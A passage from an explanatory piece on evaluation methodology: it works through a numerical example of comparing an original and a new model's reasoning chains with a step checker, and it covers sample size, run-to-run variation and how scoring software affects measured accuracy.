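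Testers could combine the two kinds of test by giving the same questions to the original and the new model, then running every chain through the same step checker. This is a suggestion, not a description of an existing study. Because the two models may divide their reasoning into different steps, the simplest approach would be to record whether each whole chain passes and, if it doesn't, which step fails first.

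Suppose the original and new models answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so their accuracy is identical. The original's chains pass the step check on 600 questions and the new model's on 500. If the new model passes on 50 questions where the original failed and fails on 150 where the original passed, their step-check results differ on 20% of the questions. The formula for sample size would also apply to these pass rates, and with a 2-point margin it gives about 3,100 questions.

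The same model can write different chains for the same question, so testers should also run the original model twice to see how much of the difference comes from ordinary variation. The translator could still distort the comparison if it handles one model's wording better than the other's, so people would need to review a sample of the formulas from both models. They would also need to check the scoring software. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the method for extracting final answers from the same text raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.
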